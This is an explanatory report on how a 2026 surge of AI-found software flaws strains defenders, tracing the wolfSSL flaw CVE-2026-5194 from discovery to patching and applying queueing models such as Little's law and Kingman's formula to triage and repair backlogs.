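# Defender capacity limits during a surge of AI-found software flaws

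## From a found flaw to a patched machine

Defender capacity is how much checking, fixing and installing the people who protect software can do in a given time. It became a pressing limit in 2026, when AI systems began to find software flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic (2026), one of the companies that build such systems, counted 5,087 flaws that it had reported to open-source projects by 2 November, and knew of fixes for 629. Part of that gap exists because some of the reports were only days old, and the rest is the subject here.

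A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to do harm. Many bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not flaws in this sense. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw in an attack. A fix, or patch, is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects a machine only once someone has installed it. Flaws that become public usually get a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it, so the maker has had zero days to respond. An n-day is a flaw that attackers use after it is public or after a fix exists.

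### The route of one flaw

wolfSSL is an open-source library, which is to say a body of ready-made code that other programs build in. It encrypts connections for billions of devices, among them sensors, shop tills, routers and factory machinery. Part of its job is to check certificates, the signed digital documents that identify a website or server. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had not yet announced, found a way to make wolfSSL accept a forged certificate. With it an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to a visitor, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained. The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2026-5194.

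The mistake had been in the code since 2017, according to Reevely (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cracked software open like an egg. It’s just the beginning*. The company behind the library, also called wolfSSL, had been using automatic code analysis, outside audits, AI tools of its own and fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed input to see what breaks. It was also spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models, and conceded that none of them found what Mythos did. Finding flaws had always been slow because it took rare skill and long attention, here over some two million lines of code, but AI has sped it up.

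The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. The finder's side usually does this first, and then the people who maintain the software do it again. Anthropic's own security staff checked the wolfSSL flaw, but for most of this work the company uses six outside security firms, whose researchers reproduce each finding, rate it and write it up. Anthropic describes this human review as the step that limits how fast it reports flaws. Maintainers also have other reports to read. Anthony Hu, the wolfSSL engineer on duty that week in late March, received eighty. Some were unimportant and some were wrong, but every one had to be checked, and soon as many as ten engineers were working on them at once. Reevely quotes Daniel Stenberg, a colleague of Hu's who wrote the file-transfer tool cURL, complaining that worthless reports sometimes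 take "a long time to debunk".

The finder also has to decide whom to tell. Under direct disclosure, finder and maker settle the matter privately and may never inform anyone else. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw, possibly without warning the maker. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix, by convention 90 days, before publishing. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines the term more strictly, to include an intermediary who helps the two sides work together. In the wolfSSL case, this stage went about as smoothly as it can. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic logged the flaw, reported it and received the maintainers' acknowledgement on 26 March. The report came from Nicholas Carlini, a well-known researcher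 who offered to talk the engineers through it. An unknown finder who reports a flaw to a busy volunteer can expect to wait longer.

Writing the fix took hours. Anthropic had attached a suggested patch, and wolfSSL had paid engineers to work on it. The company also tests every change automatically, on several platforms and partly on hardware in its own offices, because a careless repair to an encryption library can break the products that rely on it. Even so, wolfSSL put its average time from report to fix at 36 hours. That is quick for open-source software, where many maintainers are volunteers who fit this work around a job. Anthropic gave an average of two weeks for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found across open-source software. The true average is probably longer, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still waiting for a patch, and slow fixes aren't counted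 until they are finished.

Most users get a fix only when the project releases a new version. wolfSSL released version 5.9.1 on 8 April, thirteen days after the report, so writing this fix accounts for very little of the delay. The release fixed 22 CVEs, and the notes that Solar Designer (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* show ratings from critical to low. Bundling fixes makes sense because each release requires the project to do a round of testing and every user to install an update. But a cautious user who wanted the security fix also had to accept and test other changes, since wolfSSL announced that the same version turned on a new encryption method by default and added several features.

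Meanwhile, wolfSSL, which may number the flaws in its own products, reserved a catalogue number for this one on 30 March and published the entry on 9 April, as the copy held by the European database GCVE (2026) shows. The company scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity; the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.1 on an older version of the same scale. Many organisations depend on this work because their scanning tools look for catalogue entries and their staff read official warnings. On 13 April, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) urged users to update. Delays at this stage occur because analysts have to work out which versions the flaw affects and how bad it is before the entry is of much use.

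Installation involves by far the most people. Hardly anyone installs wolfSSL directly; most people have it inside a router or operating system, and each supplier in between has its own queue. Each supplier must first find out whether the flaw affects its products, since it matters only in copies of wolfSSL that check certificates and have certain types of digital signature switched on together. Microsoft and Red Hat both had to do this even for products that their published notices then listed as unaffected. A week after the catalogue entry appeared, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) still listed several versions of the operating system as "Needs evaluation".

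Debian, another widely used operating system, had put the new wolfSSL into its development versions by May. Its three released versions, including the current one, were still vulnerable, and Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* marked the problem there as a "Minor issue" that could wait, although wolfSSL had called the flaw critical. Presumably wolfSSL was rating the worst case on any device, while Debian was rating how much the flaw mattered within Debian. Both judgements may be sound, but machines running the released versions still have the flaw. The router software OpenWrt included wolfSSL 5.9.1 in a later release, which each router's owner then had to install. A device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates may keep the flaw for as long as it runs.

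### Queues, and a law about them

Every stage on this route is a queue, where work arrives, waits, and leaves when somebody has dealt with it. Four quantities describe each queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of new items per unit of time, such as reports per week. The service rate, μ, is the most items that the people at that stage can finish per unit of time. Throughput is the number they actually finish per unit of time, which falls below the service rate when too little work comes in. The backlog is the number of known flaws that have not yet been fixed or, for an organisation that runs the software, not yet fixed on its own machines. When wolfSSL put ten engineers on Hu's inbox, it raised the service rate of triage but took those engineers away from other work.

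Backlog and delay are tied together by a formula that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

average backlog = arrival rate × average time in the system

In symbols this is L = λW. Suppose a small project receives five valid reports a week, and a report takes two weeks on average from arrival to released fix. The project will then have about 5 × 2 = 10 reports open at any moment. If every report takes exactly two weeks, for example, the open reports are the ten that arrived in the last two weeks. The formula can also be used to calculate the average time to a fix from the number of open reports. A project that holds a steady 40 open reports while five arrive and five leave each week takes an average of 40 ÷ 5 = 8 weeks per report. This can happen even if no single fix needs more than an afternoon of work, because the eight weeks include waiting, which is often nearly all of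 the time.

Little's law holds regardless of the order in which people take the work or how uneven the jobs are, but it requires arrivals and departures to balance over the long run. If 20 reports a week reach a project that can finish only eight, the backlog grows by 12 every week and never settles around an average, so the formula doesn't apply.

### Who knows about the flaw

The danger from a flaw depends heavily on who knows about it, which a count of open reports doesn't show. As far as anyone can tell, nobody knew about the flaw in wolfSSL from 2017 until March 2026, so nobody could exploit it, even though every device that contained the faulty code was exposed. But defenders cannot distinguish a flaw that nobody has found from one that only an attacker has found. Both belong to the latent pool, the flaws in software that no defender has discovered.

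Between 26 March and 8 April, as far as anyone can tell, only defenders knew about the flaw. An attack in that period would have required a leak or a second, independent discovery. Such discoveries do happen. The security company VulnCheck counted 18 of Anthropic's public findings that had already been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Some of those fixes may have been accidental, since a programmer can remove a flaw while rewriting code for another reason. But VulnCheck also describes several researchers reporting the same AI-found flaw, and an attacker may also find what a researcher can find with an AI model. Each week that a finding waits for triage or a fix lengthens the period in which only defenders know about it.

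The 8 April release protected users who installed it from this flaw, but left those who didn't at greater risk than the day before. A public fix shows roughly where the mistake was, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic gave users some time by withholding its technical account until 2 June, 55 days after the release, but it could not hide the changed code because the project is open source.

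In the worst state, which a flaw can reach from any of the others, attackers know of the flaw and have an exploit for it. If attackers find it first, it is a zero-day, no fix exists, and defenders may learn of it only from the damage. If attackers work it out from the published fix, it is an n-day, and a machine's protection depends mostly on whether its owner has installed the update. Early evidence suggests that the wolfSSL flaw did not reach this state. On 21 April, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed it as not exploited in an assessment that GCVE reproduces.

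Finding a flaw does not make any machine safer by itself. People still have to check the flaw, fix it, release the fix and get it installed. If they do this quickly, an attacker who later finds the same flaw has little left to exploit. If they are slow, flaws that are known but not fully repaired build up. Attackers may rediscover these flaws before the fixes are released, or learn about them afterwards by reading the fixes. Leaving flaws unfound is not safe either once attackers have similar tools for finding them.

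In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and that the limit now lay in verifying, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic has an interest in that view because it makes one of the tools that find flaws. The route of CVE-2026-5194 fits the view well enough, but a single flaw in a well-staffed project cannot show whether the speed of repair decides who gains when discovery suddenly speeds up. Defenders gain if fewer machines are left open to flaws that attackers can use, and attackers gain if more are. Attackers might lack the means or the motive to exploit most of the flaws found, in which case slow repair would do less harm than it seems to. The outcome might instead depend on which side gets the better finding tools first.

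## How large the 2026 surge is and how long it could last

By mid-November 2026, the CVE catalogue had added about twice as many flaws as in all of 2025. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that CVE.ICU, a site that tallies the catalogue, counted 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Counts differ between sources. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, put the 2025 total at 49,972, Computer Weekly reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave only 93,450 for 2026 on 9 November, which is hard to reconcile with the company's count four days later unless the earlier figure was out of date. The totals are probably accurate to within several per cent, which is enough here.

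Most of the rise came after April. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security analysts counted 5,045 disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Two other counts use the catalogue's publication dates. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found 20,293 entries from January to April, and the website Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 for the first eight months. Together, these give averages of about 5,100 a month through April and 9,400 a month from May to August. The catalogue must then have gained roughly 16,000 a month to reach CVE.ICU's mid-November total. This last figure combines counts from Zero Day Clock and CVE.ICU, but the pace would still have risen in the autumn if either count were off by a few thousand.

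Forecasters underestimated the surge. In February FIRST gave a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000, according to Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (2026). By late September CISA had counted more than 67,000. Greig also mentions a full-year projection of 96,000, which the catalogue passed with about six weeks left in the year. The November total is still within FIRST's February interval, but that interval is too wide to exclude much, running from well below the 2025 total to more than double it.

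APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), among others, put the catalogue's growth at 46% above the original forecast. That figure needs care because Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, calculated it from a baseline of 43,757 entries for the year, far below FIRST's published median. A third of that median is about 19,800, so the 20,293 entries in the first four months were almost exactly on forecast. Entries did not go well above the forecast until the summer.

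### How much of the growth is real

Gamblin traced more than half of the growth in those first four months to GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. GitHub has its own list of flaws, many of which had no CVE number, and in 2026 it was giving numbers to the old entries. It published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck, which can number flaws that no other body has claimed, went from 26 to 837. People already knew about many of these flaws, and numbering those makes the catalogue more complete without adding new discoveries. Gamblin accepts that discovery grew more slowly than the count.

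More organisations can also issue CVE numbers now. CISA reported more than 460 in September 2025, and the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reported over 500 in May 2026. Zero Day Clock attributes part of the growth in entries to this increase. It can explain only part, because about a tenth more issuers would not double the number of entries unless the new issuers published far more than existing ones.

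Neither change explains the summer well. At its spring pace, GitHub would have supplied about 1,100 of August's 10,740. A count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids most of the problem by including only 21 well-known organisations, among them Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, Linux and Mozilla. It includes GitHub only for GitHub's own products, which leaves out the old entries. Epoch AI's count of high- and critical-severity flaws in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is the best evidence that the surge is real. Epoch AI warns that some of the spike may have come from more people looking for flaws. That would reduce the share of the surge credited to AI tools, but not the number of flaws that need fixing.

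The growth varies widely between software makers. By mid-May, entries were up 563% on the year before for Google's Chrome browser, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla, according to *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026). Chrome's percentage is so high partly because it had only 52 entries in the first four months of 2025. Google's analysts found that a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures. The total can therefore double while some makers' workloads stay the same and others' grow fivefold.

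It is harder to say how much of this growth AI caused. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck still thinks AI-assisted searching drives most of the growth, Cornelißen reports. This is consistent with the low count, because many researchers and companies now search code with AI tools. Bressers's view is an expert's judgement, and nobody can check it by counting CVEs, because an entry doesn't have to name the tool the finder used.

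### What a CVE count leaves out

Even a perfectly consistent count of CVEs would be a poor measure of work. An entry appears near the end of the route that the wolfSSL flaw took, so the count measures how quickly people write entries. Gamblin found that they publish 43% of entries on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and 8% at weekends. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip in the numbers often means that people were ill or on holiday.

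CVE counts leave out much of the work of triage. Early in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, describe sending Mozilla 112 separate reports, which led to 22 CVEs. Mozilla's engineers had to look at all 112, about five for each CVE. They had agreed to this and had asked for the findings in bulk, but a small project that received reports in the same proportion would have far more work than its CVE count suggests.

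The CVE count can also understate how many flaws need fixing. Mozilla published 176 CVEs from January to April, by Gamblin's count, but two Firefox releases in that period fixed 293 flaws that Anthropic's models had found, 22 in the first and 271 in the second. The CVE count is lower because Mozilla often groups similar memory bugs under one CVE. Some software never appears in the catalogue at all, such as the throwaway applications that people now have AI assistants build for them, according to Help Net Security.

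The count mostly overstates the work for people who install fixes. Wilson (2026) reports in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that a single update has recently contained as many as 1,000 fixes, and an organisation tests and installs that update once. Attackers also use only a small share of flaws, and Trend Micro (2026) notes that the share rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. According to Help Net Security's account of FIRST's June forecast, teams that maintain code should expect roughly double the work, while teams that patch running systems can expect a steady load for the rest of the year. FIRST expected 66,000 CVEs when it gave that advice, so at least its estimate for teams that maintain code now looks too low.

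### A pool that empties or refills

How long the surge lasts depends on how many flaws are left to find and how quickly new ones appear. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this using the latent pool. Three things change its size:

change in the pool = flaws introduced − flaws found − flaws removed unseen

In symbols, this is dU/dt = η − d − χ, where U is the number of flaws in the pool. Programmers introduce flaws when they write new code, update a library or change a configuration. They also remove some flaws without noticing them when they rewrite or retire old code.

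The number of flaws found in a month, d, depends on the number there are to find, U. If f is the chance that searchers find any given flaw in a month without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by k, then d = k × f × U. Some findings turn out to be wrong or harmless, so the arrival rate at the repair queue is λ = θ × d, where θ is the share of findings that somebody needs to act on.

Suppose that a collection of software contains 10,000 hidden flaws and people find 1% of them, or 100, a month. Assume for simplicity that every finding is valid and that programmers remove only flaws that have been found. If AI tools raise the monthly rate to 10%, people find 1,000 flaws in the first month. The number they find in later months depends on how many new flaws programmers add.

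| Month after the tools arrive | Found, with no new flaws | Found, with 100 new flaws a month | Found, with 400 new flaws a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 531 | 578 | 719 |
| 13 | 282 | 354 | 569 |
| 25 | 80 | 172 | 448 |
| Eventually | 0 | 100 | 400 |

With no new flaws, the surge passes, and before the end of the second year people are finding fewer flaws than they did before the tools arrived. With 400 new flaws a month, the number found never falls below four times the old rate. In the middle column, the surge passes even though programmers keep adding flaws, because they add only as many as people were finding before the tools arrived. New flaws therefore keep the discovery rate permanently higher only if programmers were already adding them faster than people used to find them, or if they start to do so now.

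Better tools make the peak higher and the decline faster, but they don't change the level at which the number of flaws found settles. That level depends only on how many new flaws are introduced, minus those that programmers remove before anyone finds them. Faghani similarly distinguishes between a temporary surge, as searchers work through the existing flaws, and a lasting minimum rate of new reports.

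Nobody can look up which column of the table real software belongs in, because undiscovered flaws can't be counted. Faghani's simulations use assumed values. The model also treats all the flaws in a system as equally easy to find. In practice people find the easy ones first, so a real surge would probably fall faster at first than the table shows, but last longer.

### Is the pool running out?

Mozilla thinks the supply of undiscovered flaws can be exhausted. In April, it released Firefox 150 with fixes for the 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. *The zero-days are numbered*, which Mozilla published the same week, concludes that "the defects are finite". Mozilla had found no type of flaw that humans can find and the model can't. It had also seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which it explains by the fact that programmers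 build Firefox in separate parts that people can reason about. If human understanding limits how obscure a flaw can be, and the model has reached that limit, then defenders can in time find every flaw.

The second step is weaker, because the flaws a model finds are weak evidence about the flaws it misses. Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 Firefox files over two weeks and found 22 flaws. Mythos Preview then found 271 in the same browser, which was already one of the most heavily tested open-source programs in the world. The two searches may have differed in effort and in the code they covered, so they don't cleanly compare the models. But if the first search had stopped turning up flaws, it would have been badly wrong to conclude that few were left. A real test of Mozilla's view would be whether a later, stronger model that searches Firefox just as hard finds few flaws.

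Research that predates AI tools found that software runs out of flaws slowly, if at all. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined how often people found flaws in several operating systems as the software aged. The data were consistent with a constant rate over long periods, and Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws was making software noticeably safer. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reported somewhat more hopeful results in *Milk or Wine*. They followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found that people reported fewer and fewer flaws in its oldest code. But the decline was slow, and the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code with unusual care, so ordinary software may well do worse.

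These results count less against Mozilla than they seem to. In the example above, people who find 1% of a pool each month shrink it by only about 11% in a year even if nobody adds to it, and a change that small is easy to miss in uneven yearly counts. Rescorla's flat rate is what one would expect from slow searching in a large pool. If AI made the search ten times as fast for every flaw, Ozment and Schechter's 2.6 years would become about three months. The speedup may not be that uniform, since the flaws that survive longest are presumably the hardest to find, but old evidence about how slowly humans shrank the pool doesn't establish how quickly machines can.

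The stronger objection concerns new code. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws might then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. A simpler concern is that if AI lets people write several times as much code, and each thousand lines contains as many flaws as before, η rises several times over and the lasting floor rises with it. Developers could offset this by running the same search tools on new code before they release it. A company like Mozilla can do that, but the author of a throwaway application probably won't.

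Depletion would also look different in the total than in any one program, because each project has its own pool of flaws and the searches start at different times. Anthropic says it had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, but there are vastly more projects than that. If every project has a surge of about a year, but the surges start at different times over several years, the catalogue will keep growing long after Firefox's surge has ended. Triage delays prolong the overall surge further, because findings now awaiting review will not reach maintainers until next year. The rising totals of autumn 2026 are therefore not evidence against Mozilla's view of Firefox, though they do suggest that the overall surge will not end quickly.

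FIRST's longer forecast, also from February, had medians of 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, both lower than its median for 2026. The forecast's upper bound for 2028 was nearly 193,000, according to SecurityBrief UK. FIRST made the forecast before the surge, and the 2026 count had already passed both medians by September, so the upper part of the range now deserves more weight than the middle.

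### When two finders find the same flaw

Rediscovery, in which different people independently find the same flaw, is one of the few clues to how many flaws exist in total. Suppose that two tools search the same program and each finds 100 flaws. If 20 of them are the same, the second tool found a fifth of the first tool's flaws and presumably about a fifth of all the flaws, so the program had around 500. If only five are the same, it had around 2,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. For software, the estimate is likely to be too low, because two tools tend to find the same easy flaws.

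Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery by humans and got different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, covers more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws behind them. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, covers more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and OpenSSL, an encryption library, and estimates that a second party finds 15% to 20% within a year. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. People who stockpile exploits have good reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, while the flaws in *Taking Stock* came from popular software that many researchers were searching at once, often for a reward.

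There are cases of rediscovery involving AI tools, but so far no rate comparable to the 2017 figures. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Some of the 18 Anthropic findings that turned out to have been fixed already may be similar. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two to more than 1,600, or 4.4% of the total. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while they wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many findings it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings, so the 4.4% is not a rediscovery rate.

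The Firefox searches can't provide an overlap rate either, because Mozilla had already fixed most of what Opus 4.6 found by the time it released the version with fixes for the flaws Mythos Preview found. A proper measurement would need two different models to search the same version of a program without access to each other's results. If their findings overlapped heavily, defenders could expect their own searches to find much of what an attacker with a similar model would find, but they would also have less time to fix it.

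## How a repair queue behaves near and past its limit

A surge delays repairs more when the team is already busy. Utilisation (ρ) measures how busy a team is by dividing the arrival rate of flaws (λ) by the team's service rate (μ), so ρ = λ/μ. A team that can fix 10 flaws a week and receives 8 has a utilisation of 0.8. It will still usually have some flaws waiting, because reports arrive irregularly. In a quiet week it runs out of flaws to fix, and it can't save the unused hours for a busy week.

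### A team that can keep up

In the simplest model of such a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, reports arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. Job times follow an exponential distribution, so most fixes are fairly quick and very few take many times the average. The team works on one flaw at a time, and no report leaves the queue without a fix. If λ is below μ, the long-run average time from a report's arrival to its fix, waiting and work together, is

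average time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

For the team that can fix 10 flaws a week, this gives the times below. The backlogs follow from Little's law.

| Reports a week | Utilisation | Average time to a fix | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 10 weeks | 99 |

When reports rise from 8 to 9.9 a week, the load grows by less than a quarter, but the average time to a fix becomes twenty times as long. In the formula, that time depends only on the team's spare capacity, which is the gap between the rate at which it can fix flaws and the rate at which reports arrive. That gap shrinks from two fixes a week to a tenth of one. The team is hardly ever idle at either 9.5 or 9.9 reports a week, but flaws stay open five times as long at 9.9.

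The order in which the team fixes flaws doesn't change these averages, as long as the team doesn't pick quick jobs first. Fixing urgent flaws first shortens the wait for those flaws and lengthens it for the rest. A team that starts with an empty queue gets close to its long-run average within months at 8 reports a week, but needs years at 9.5 and decades at 9.9. No real project stays at exactly 9.9 for that long, so the queue would only move slowly towards the ten weeks in the last row.

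Real queues are usually more irregular than this. Finders often send reports in batches, as Anthropic did to Mozilla, and a one-line correction takes far less work than a redesign. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published a formula that allows for both. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to office work done with AI tools. It is

average wait before work starts ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c<sub>a</sub>² + c<sub>s</sub>²)/2 × average job time

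The middle factor measures irregularity. The term c<sub>a</sub>² is the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of the average gap, and c<sub>s</sub>² is the same calculation for job times. Both are 0 if the gaps and job times never vary, and both are 1 in the M/M/1 model. In that model, a flaw sent to the team with 8 reports a week waits on average 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 weeks before work on it starts. The work takes another 0.1 weeks, which gives the total of half a week in the table.

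If 19 fixes in 20 take a quarter of a day and the twentieth takes just over five days, the average fix still takes half a day, or a tenth of a working week. But c<sub>s</sub>² rises to 4.75 and the average wait rises to 1.15 weeks. If the reports also come in clumps that average three, c<sub>a</sub>² is about 5 and the wait is nearly two weeks. With more regular work, the wait would become that long only at 9.5 reports a week. Kingman's formula becomes exact as utilisation approaches 1, and Bartolucci and Vivo describe it as reasonably accurate at moderate loads.

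A change that speeds up the average job can therefore still lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which AI cuts the average task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks come back later for long corrections, so c<sub>s</sub>² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. With one task arriving every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 with it. The time saved outweighs the added irregularity only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the team is then so close to its limit that a little spare capacity greatly shortens the wait.

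Job times in real projects are very uneven. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined 1,672 resolved issues from a general tracker for Apache open-source projects, not only security reports. The average resolution time was 10.7 times the median, so a few very old issues made up most of the total delay. Stucke also modelled how long critical issues would take if the projects reserved part of their capacity for them. The modelled average was 46.7 days at a utilisation of 0.5, 137.5 days at 0.7 and 640 days at 0.9.

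Kingman's formula predicts that steep rise, but the numbers of days are doubtful. The model treats everyone working in parallel as one very fast worker, so it gives a total of 46.7 days for issues that, by Stucke's own estimate, take an average of 123 days even without congestion.

### More reports than the team can fix

The M/M/1 formula, like Little's law, doesn't apply to an overloaded team. If 20 reports a week reach the team that can fix ten, the formula gives an impossible average time of minus a tenth of a week. For an overloaded team, it is enough to count what comes in and what goes out. Faghani does this by setting the growth of the backlog equal to arrivals minus fixes, with fixes limited by capacity.

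Suppose that the team normally receives 8 reports a week, and that arrivals jump to 20 for 12 weeks and then return to 8. During the surge the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 120. (This leaves out the handful of flaws that were open at the start.) Afterwards the team can fix two more flaws a week than it receives, so it needs 60 weeks to clear the 120. A surge that lasted less than three months has kept the team behind for well over a year. In general,

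drain time = (surge rate − μ) × length of the surge / (μ − normal rate)

Extra capacity makes the backlog smaller and also makes it shrink faster. The table compares the effects of raising the team's capacity from 10 to 12 at different times. The last column gives a rough measure of exposure in flaw-weeks, where one flaw-week is one flaw left open for one week.

| Capacity | Backlog at the surge's end | Weeks to clear it afterwards | Flaw-weeks of backlog |
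|---|---|---|---|
| 10 throughout | 120 | 60 | 4,320 |
| 12 during the surge only | 96 | 48 | 2,880 |
| 12 from the surge's end | 120 | 30 | 2,520 |
| 12 from the first week onwards | 96 | 24 | 1,728 |

Adding a fifth more capacity from the first week cuts the drain from 60 weeks to 24. A team that waits until the end of the surge to add the same capacity still gets most of that gain, with a drain of 30 weeks. Extra capacity during the surge alone shortens the drain less, but only because the team has it for 12 weeks instead of 30. In every row, each additional fix shortens the drain by half a week because the original team reduces its backlog by only two flaws a week. An early fix saves more flaw-weeks than a late one because it closes a flaw that would otherwise have stayed open longer.

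The formula is very sensitive to the normal arrival rate. If arrivals settle at 9 a week after the surge instead of 8, clearing the backlog takes 120 weeks. At 9.5 it takes 240, and at 10 the backlog never clears. Forecasts of when a backlog will clear are therefore unreliable whenever arrivals are rising.

The National Vulnerability Database went through this before the AI surge. Its staff, who add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, fell behind in February 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s vulnerability database logjam is still growing despite attempts to clear it* (2025) reports that, at the rates of summer 2024, they should have caught up by March 2025. But submissions grew by 32% in 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges*, the number of unprocessed entries rose from about 17,000 in August 2024 to 25,000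 in March 2025. A 32% increase would take the ten-a-week team from 8 reports a week to 10.6, past its limit.

An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the goal for clearing the backlog had been unrealistic. NIST, which runs the database, processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. In 2026 it stopped trying to process every entry.

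The 12-week surge also ends more neatly than a real one would. In the earlier example of 10,000 hidden flaws, discoveries jumped from 100 a month to 1,000 and then fell gradually. Suppose the maintainers can fix 125 flaws a month, which gave them a utilisation of 0.8 before the jump. If programmers add no new flaws, discoveries don't fall below 125 a month until month 21. The backlog grows until then, reaching about 6,300, even though discoveries have been falling since the first month. It clears around month 80, because fixing 10,000 flaws at 125 a month takes 80 months.

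If programmers add 100 new flaws a month, the maintainers eventually have spare capacity of only 25 a month and need 30 years to clear the backlog. If programmers add 400 a month, the backlog grows indefinitely. Nobody would leave capacity unchanged for 30 years, but the calculation shows why the long-term rate of new reports matters more than the height of the peak. Defenders can work through the backlog from a peak if they have spare capacity afterwards. If the long-term rate exceeds their capacity, they have to raise capacity, reduce the number of reports or leave some flaws unfixed.

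### Stages in a row

A flaw passes through several queues before a machine is safe. Suppose a project can triage 15 reports, write 10 fixes, and test and release 25 fixes a week. If 8 valid reports arrive each week, the M/M/1 formula gives average times of 0.14 weeks for triage, 0.5 for writing and 0.06 for release, a total of 0.7 weeks. Doubling the release capacity would save about 0.04 weeks, while raising the writing capacity from 10 fixes a week to 12 would save 0.25 weeks.

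Writing fixes is the bottleneck here, the slowest stage, so it sets the throughput of the whole series in an overload. If 20 reports arrive each week and triage passes 15 to the developers, the other five join a pile of unread reports. The developers fix 10 of the 15, and the other five join a pile of confirmed flaws. If the project doubles its triage capacity, all 20 reports reach the developers, who still fix 10. The total backlog grows by 10 a week, as before, but all of the growth is now in confirmed flaws waiting for fixes. If the project instead doubles its capacity to write fixes, throughput rises from 10 to only 15, because triage is then the slowest stage.

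The bottleneck can be a few people within a stage. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a shortage of senior reviewers or specialists often limits a whole organisation's capacity to what that small group can handle. If only two people are allowed to approve changes to an encryption library, adding three programmers may not increase the rate of repairs. They also describe a software team in which AI speeds up the writing of code and the bottleneck moves to checking it, much as it did when Anthropic sped up the search for flaws.

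Moving a bottleneck can make the waiting flaws more or less dangerous, even when their number stays the same. If software makers publish fixes faster than organisations can install them, part of the backlog moves from maintainers' private lists into public view, where attackers can study it. This helps organisations that install fixes quickly but may hurt those already at their limit.

### Models fitted to real records

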